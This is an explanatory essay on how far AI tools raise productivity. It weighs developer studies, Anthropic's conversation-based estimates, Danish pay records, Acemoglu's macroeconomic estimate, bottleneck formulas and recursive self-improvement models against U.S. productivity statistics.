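Developers still have to turn merged code into a product people can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare those who adopted AI with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40 per cent. The cumulative increase was 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents. But MIT Sloan reports that these developers started only 50 per cent more projects and put out 30 per cent more releases.

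Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard formula with this elasticity, output is

(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work done by AI, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A rises by 180 per cent to 2.8 while H stays at 1, output rises by 24 per cent. Even an unlimited amount of AI work would raise it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are invented for this example, but they show how a large increase in coding can lead to a small increase in finished software.

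Besides review, the human effort in this formula includes deciding what to build, trying it out with users and preparing it for release. We can't tell from the overall figures which of these takes the most time. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure, because a team that publishes an update every month may put more into each one.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage, a problem that faster review wouldn't fix.

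The choice of measure can make the gap between code and releases look even larger. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) cites a 741 per cent increase in code written and a 20 per cent increase in releases. The amount of code is a particularly poor measure of useful work, because a model can write a hundred lines when ten would be enough. The share of code written by AI also does not show how much AI adds to output. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States but increased developers' quarterly output by only 3.6 per cent.

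### Estimating savings from conversations

In November 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take with and without AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude cut that time by about 80 per cent. The method doesn't depend on users' memories, but the results are a model's guesses about how useful its own company's models were.

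The conversations also don't show what happened afterwards. Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't count the time people spent checking or reworking Claude's output elsewhere. An 80 per cent cut reduces a 90-minute task to 18 minutes, which saves 72. If the user then checks the answer for half an hour, the saving falls to 42 minutes. If a third of the answers also prove useless and the user does those tasks by hand, the average time is

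18 + 30 + (1/3 × 90) = 78 minutes

and the saving is only 12 minutes. The checking time and failure rate here are invented, but neither is extreme.

Anthropic had calculated that the time saved by using Claude could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. In January 2026 it adjusted its estimates for whether Claude seemed to have completed each task. This lowered the figure to about 1.2 points based on chat conversations, and to about 1.0 based on use through its programming interface, where businesses build Claude into their own software. But Claude judged success from the conversation, where a convincing wrong answer can look like a right one. The adjustment also leaves out the time spent checking answers that turn out to be correct.

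### Danish pay records and company profits

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to official data on the hours and earnings their employers recorded. Those who used AI chatbots reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time. In their 2025 paper, Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable effect of the chatbots on hours or earnings and ruled out average effects above 1 per cent. In a later version, which followed workers until two years after ChatGPT's launch, they ruled out effects above 2 per cent.

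Workers may have saved time even though their hours didn't change, because someone who finishes a report early usually starts on the next task, and many employment contracts fix the number of hours. The Danish data better support the conclusion that employers hadn't yet cut hours or raised pay noticeably because of AI. The survey also found that AI had created new tasks for about 8 per cent of workers, including some who didn't use it, such as teachers who now had to look for AI-written homework. Respondents who used AI had models from 2023 and 2024, so their time savings may differ from those of current users.

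Company profits are just as hard to interpret. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 per cent of respondents reported that AI had had any effect on their company's operating profit. That share had hardly changed in a year, although the share of large firms expanding their use of AI agents had risen from 27 to 40 per cent. These answers are managers' estimates, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. A firm's staff may also work faster without raising its profit, if the firm spends the savings on AI subscriptions or passes them on to customers through lower prices.

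### Where the trials agree

The largest self-reported savings fit poorly with the other evidence. Eleven hours is more than a quarter of a 40-hour week, while the Danish users' 3 per cent is just over an hour. Newer models and a sample with more technology workers may explain part of the gap. But even the scribe tested in a randomized trial saved doctors only half an hour a day, or about two and a half hours in a five-day week.

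Records of programmers' work match the trials better. The developers studied by He and colleagues had a 12 per cent increase when they first used AI, which is within the range of 6 to 46 per cent from the pooled Copilot trials. Their later gains are much larger than those trials found. He and colleagues think developers improved as they used the tools more, which a short trial would miss. However, better models came out in the same months, and the records don't show which model each developer used.

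Data from the study by He also fit METR's finding that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI on large, established programs. Developers in He's study gained the most in code repositories created since 2022 and almost nothing in the oldest ones.

In most trials, less experienced workers gained more than experienced ones, but a study by He and colleagues found no clear difference between junior and senior developers. Its count of pull requests may miss a difference, though, because it covers what each person wrote, not the time they spent reviewing other people's code. If senior developers do more of this work, the doubled review load fell mainly on them.

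## From time saved to economic transformation

The Danish chatbot users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time. If every worker in a country saved that much and filled the time with equally useful work, output would see a one-time rise of about 3 per cent. If that rise were spread over ten years, it would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. Growth would then fall back to its old rate unless the tools kept improving or people kept finding new uses for them.

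Many people also have jobs in which a chatbot can do very little. An estimate for a whole economy therefore has to combine the saving per task with the share of the economy made up of tasks that a chatbot can help with.

### Acemoglu's estimate, factor by factor

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, gives the best-known estimate of this kind, which is also one of the lowest. Acemoglu first circulated the paper in 2024. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem. If AI works by making individual tasks cheaper, the productivity gain across the economy is roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving. For example, if a task accounts for 5 per cent of all costs and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5 per cent fewer resources.

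Acemoglu's calculation multiplies four numbers.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | about 20% | A 2023 study of American job tasks by OpenAI and others |
| Share of those tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% | A 2024 study of computer vision |
| Labour cost saved on each task | 27% | Early trials of writing and customer support |
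| Labour's share of the cost of these tasks | about 53.5% | Industry data |

The result is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

or a rise of 0.66 per cent over ten years in total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and equipment.

Acemoglu then lowers this figure because the early trials used tasks with a clear measure of success. He expects smaller savings where the right answer depends on context and the quality of the work is hard to judge. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his final estimate of the productivity gain as roughly 0.05 per cent a year, compared with average American productivity growth of about 2 per cent a year since 1947. He estimates that GDP will rise by more, 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the decade, because he also expects firms to invest more.

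The 27 per cent saving already includes whatever checking people did in the trials, but most of Noy and Zhang's writers did very little. If careful checking halved the saving to 13.5 per cent, the ten-year gain would fall from 0.66 to 0.33 per cent. It would probably fall further, since some tasks would no longer be worth automating. If the share of exposed tasks worth automating also fell from 23 to 15 per cent, the gain would be about 0.22 per cent.

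However, the estimate is low mostly because Acemoglu expects AI to affect less than 5 per cent of the economy. Even if AI did all the labour in the affected tasks for free and nothing needed checking, the gain would still be only 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.535, or about 2.5 per cent over ten years.

### Wider coverage and higher estimates

That 5 per cent depends on the computer vision study, which is a questionable guide to language models. The study examined when a firm would find it worthwhile to build a system that recognises, say, spoiled food in a bakery. A small bakery can't justify the cost. A language model needs much less preparation, since the same subscription can help with letters, spreadsheets and code.

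*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects more broadly that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. His main calculation covers cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, but not new products or faster science, which he thought unlikely to matter much within ten years. He may be right about the decade, but because his calculation leaves out faster science, it isn't evidence that science won't speed up.

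Other economists have put different numbers into the same framework. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. It projects that AI will raise GDP by about 1.5 per cent by 2035, with most of the boost to growth fading afterwards. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used one formula throughout, but their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. Anthropic used its users' conversations to estimate 1.0 to 1.2 points a year, after adjusting for failed tasks.

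At 2 per cent growth, an economy doubles in 35 years. Acemoglu's first estimate would shorten this to about 34 years, and an extra percentage point of annual growth would shorten it to 23. The second change would matter a great deal to governments and workers, but it would still fall far short of another industrial revolution, which is the standard for transformative AI.

### The part of the job that doesn't speed up

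William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued for much larger effects in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They pointed out that the world's research effort was growing by less than 5 per cent a year, while the research work that AI could do was growing more than 500 times faster. They argued that once AI's contribution rivalled people's, total research effort would grow much faster, and technology would advance much faster too.

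James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, replied that the comparison was unfair because it included every improvement in computing on the AI side but no improvement in human researchers' tools. He also doubted that the trend would last. If algorithms stopped improving, for example, investors would probably spend less on computing too. He added that high benchmark scores had not yet led to much faster science.

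Moorhouse agreed there was a gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness, and gave an example of why. If AI does 20 per cent of a researcher's work a thousand times faster, and nothing can replace the rest, the researcher becomes at most 25 per cent faster overall.

To see why, let the whole job take one unit of time and let s be the share that AI speeds up by a factor of k. The other tasks still take 1 − s, and the faster ones now take s/k. The overall speed, compared with before, is

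1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With s = 0.2 and k = 1,000, the job takes 0.8 + 0.0002 = 0.8002 units, so the speed is 1/0.8002, or about 1.25. Making k larger hardly helps, because the other tasks still take 0.8 units.

The time a person spends checking the model's output limits k. If reviewing each output takes a quarter of the time the task originally took, k can't exceed 4, however fast the model is. The review times in OpenAI's GDPval study give a limit of about 3.7. The table shows how many times faster the whole job becomes.

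| Share of the job that AI speeds up | With review (k = 4) | Almost no review (k = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 91 |

Removing the review makes little difference when AI helps with a fifth of the job, because the rest of the job is the bottleneck, but the review becomes the bottleneck once AI can do nearly all of the job. So the critics' argument about review matters more as models get better at more tasks, if people keep reviewing as much as before.

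The formula assumes that the job keeps the same mix of tasks, but people can change the mix. A biologist who can get simulations written in minutes may run more of them and fewer slow laboratory experiments. Moorhouse's example only works if this kind of replacement is impossible. His main claim was that AI could make technology advance perhaps ten times faster after it matched people's contribution to research, even if people remained better at some things. He thought this was unlikely to happen by 2030. Fodor expected the practical effects of language models to take decades.

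### Verification, habits and institutions

In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey explains why the gains might be small. Earlier computing made it faster to calculate and to find, store and send information. A document found online was the same as the one on the library shelf, and a spreadsheet could pass on a wrong input but did the arithmetic correctly. AI writes the document itself, and its errors can look plausible. The people accountable for the result then have to check it, which takes the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this extra work a "verification tax".

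Frey's example is an emergency motion that the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a bankruptcy court. The motion contained fabricated citations and other errors made by AI, which the opposing lawyers found, rather than the firm's own reviewers. Frey expects these costs to fall only as courts, insurers and professions develop records and standards for AI-assisted work, which will take much longer than releasing a new model.

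Frey is probably right that AI's output takes more work to check than a spreadsheet's arithmetic. But he overstates one piece of evidence when he writes that the developers in METR's first trial lost time largely to prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The screen recordings suggest that checking can't account for the whole slowdown.

Even the boom Frey uses for comparison was modest by the standard of transformative AI. American output per hour grew by roughly 3 per cent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, about one point above the long-run average, and then slowed again. By Anthropic's estimate, AI's effect would be about as large as that of computers.

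In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for slow change. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting organisations to use those products well. A method can improve within months, but a hospital needs longer to retrain its staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Where errors can kill people, safety rules slow adoption further.

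Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. Productivity rose decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor count both electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't mean unimportant. They think AI may eventually change the economy as much as those did, and that many jobs will consist of supervising it, so that people would be paid largely for checking its work.

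Electricity is an imperfect guide to how fast AI could change the economy, because existing users can get a new version of a language model without rebuilding a factory. New firms can also organise their work around AI from the start, while old firms have to adapt. These advantages help less where the delay comes from a regulator or a patient's recovery time. Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve, takes a middle position. He expects AI to raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually", according to Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*, and says that the timing and size of the gains are uncertain.

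### Discovery by combining what people already know

An economy also grows when people discover new things to make and new ways to make them. Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh said in November 2026 that AI "could supercharge idea generation" and hold growth well above its long-run average, as Rugaber (2026) reports in *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. If most discoveries combine things people already know, a machine that retrieves and recombines well could have a very large effect, even though a critic might argue that a system that only retrieves can't have new ideas.

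Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on this possibility in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). In his model, researchers create new ideas by pairing existing ones, and some of the pairs turn out to be useful. With n ideas, the number of possible pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

Ten ideas make 45 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. Every successful pair adds another idea, which can then be paired with all the others.

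The number of possible pairs eventually grows much faster than the economy's ability to develop them. Weitzman concluded that the limit on growth would then be how much work people could put into turning promising combinations into something usable, rather than a shortage of possible ideas. His model therefore supports the view that recombination can be powerful, but it also implies that a machine that only suggests combinations will soon stop being the scarce input.

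Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that useful combinations of findings can go unnoticed in published work. Some papers reported that fish oil made blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump, and affected how blood vessels react. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off blood flow to the fingers, tended to have thick blood, sticky platelets and blood vessels that narrowed too readily. The two groups of researchers didn't cite each other. Swanson combined the findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

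Each fact was already in print, and only the connection was new. Language models seem well suited to finding such connections, because they are trained on both literatures and may link them through shared words. If this counts as retrieval, retrieval can produce a valuable medical hypothesis.

The hypothesis still had to be tested. In 1989 Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a small controlled trial in which fish oil helped patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not those whose Raynaud's came from another illness. Reading the papers had suggested a treatment, but not which patients it would help. Swanson's case is famous because it succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how many equally plausible connections would fail.

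Suppose that a field has a thousand ideas, that 50 of the 499,500 possible pairs are useful, and that laboratories can test a thousand pairs a year. Testing every pair would take about 500 years. A model that listed them all in a second would save almost no time, but a model that ranked all the useful pairs in the top 1 per cent would cut the testing to about five years, because laboratories could skip the rest.

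The bottleneck formula misses the benefit of better hypotheses. If forming a hypothesis takes one year of a ten-year drug project, doing it instantly makes the project only 11 per cent faster. But if better hypotheses raise the share of drugs that pass their trials from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials yields twice as many drugs. A model can therefore speed up discovery without making any test faster, as long as its suggestions are better than the researchers' own. If it only produces more suggestions, laboratories will have a longer queue and may waste time on worse candidates.

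Discovery should speed up first where ideas can be tested quickly, as in programming and in mathematics that a proof checker can verify. Medicine and agriculture are slower because researchers have to wait to see what happens to a patient or a crop. Automated laboratories and reliable simulations could shorten that wait, but building them is part of the development work that Weitzman thought would become scarce.

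### When AI improves AI

AI research might offer a way around the limit that bottlenecks impose. If AI helps researchers build better AI, the better system can take over tasks the first one couldn't do, and the share s in the bottleneck formula then grows above 20 per cent.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company did not find a sustained doubling in its rate of progress.

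These two results are compatible. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time and Claude did that work instantly, the bottleneck formula would give a speedup of 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. Doubling the pace would require AI to do at least half the work instantly, or to speed up the remaining work as well. Claude presumably helps with work it doesn't lead, so 1.35 isn't a firm limit. METR's later estimate of a doubled pace was too uncertain to contradict the company clearly.

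A faster pace doesn't necessarily keep rising by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would. In their model, AI progress is self-sustaining if it would continue to accelerate with no further growth in human labour or computing power. This requires

(return to research) × (research gain per unit of capability) × (capability gain from better algorithms) > 1

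The first factor compares the growth of results with the growth of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they set this factor to 1. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate the third factor at about 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index.

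The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double the research effort in turn, so each point must raise that effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The gain per point is then

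4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9 per cent, which is below the threshold. At 15 per cent per point, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and METR's first trial gives good reason to distrust programmers' estimates of their own speed. Research effort also includes experiments, which don't speed up just because engineers write code faster. These points suggest the true gain is below 9 per cent.

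The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, so the 9 per cent gain would be enough. A twofold productivity gain for engineers, or about 4 per cent per point, would still fall short. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

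Even a self-sustaining loop might not last, because AI may speed up only some parts of the research. Suppose training a model has two stages, each using half of the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power for one stage to almost zero, training still needs about half as much as before, and further work on that stage saves almost nothing. Experiments may be another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, compared with 10 per cent for final training runs. A model that proposes ten times as many experiments would help little if the company couldn't run them.

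Faster AI research would not necessarily transform the rest of the economy either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help with other valuable work. A program can quickly measure whether a new algorithm runs faster, but not whether a legal strategy is wise. AI might therefore get much better at programming and mathematics while improving slowly at work that is hard to check. Advances in AI research could still help with that work, for instance if AI researchers discovered a way for models to learn a new job from a few examples.

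### What national productivity figures can't separate

If AI is already transforming the economy, the effect should eventually appear in output per hour. The latest American figures are fairly good. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Growth in the quarter itself was about 0.9 per cent, which would compound to 3.6 per cent over a year. Productivity was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier.

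Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. The extra 0.7 points are weak evidence of an AI effect, because the later period began almost three years before ChatGPT came out and includes the pandemic, which closed many businesses and changed where people worked. The earlier period includes the financial crisis, so it may be an unusually low baseline.

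Revisions to productivity growth figures can be larger than the AI effect economists are trying to measure. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8 per cent, but by May Frey gave the figure as 1.8. The bureau has since raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. It revises its estimates as it receives more recent data on output and hours (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). With revisions of this size, economists could not detect an effect as small as Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.05 points a year, and even half a point would be hard to identify from a few quarters of data.

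Frey prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that is designed to remove the effect of firms working their staff and machines harder when demand is high. By that measure, productivity grew by only 0.2 per cent over the year to the end of 2025. This weakens the case that AI was causing a boom at that time, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect, because a loss from something else could have offset a gain from AI.

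Building AI can also raise measured output before anyone uses it productively. Jefferson notes that data centres are driving rapid growth in business investment, and some of this spending counts as output in the year firms build them. More equipment per worker can also raise output per hour. But output figures exclude the benefits people get from a free chatbot outside work, and may understate improvements in quality.

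Company surveys suggest that most of any effect is still to come. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. That is nearly half a percentage point a year, about nine times Acemoglu's estimate, but the executives are forecasting the results of their own investments.

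Economists could learn more by comparing industries that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late. They would still have to allow for the possibility that early adopters were already growing faster.
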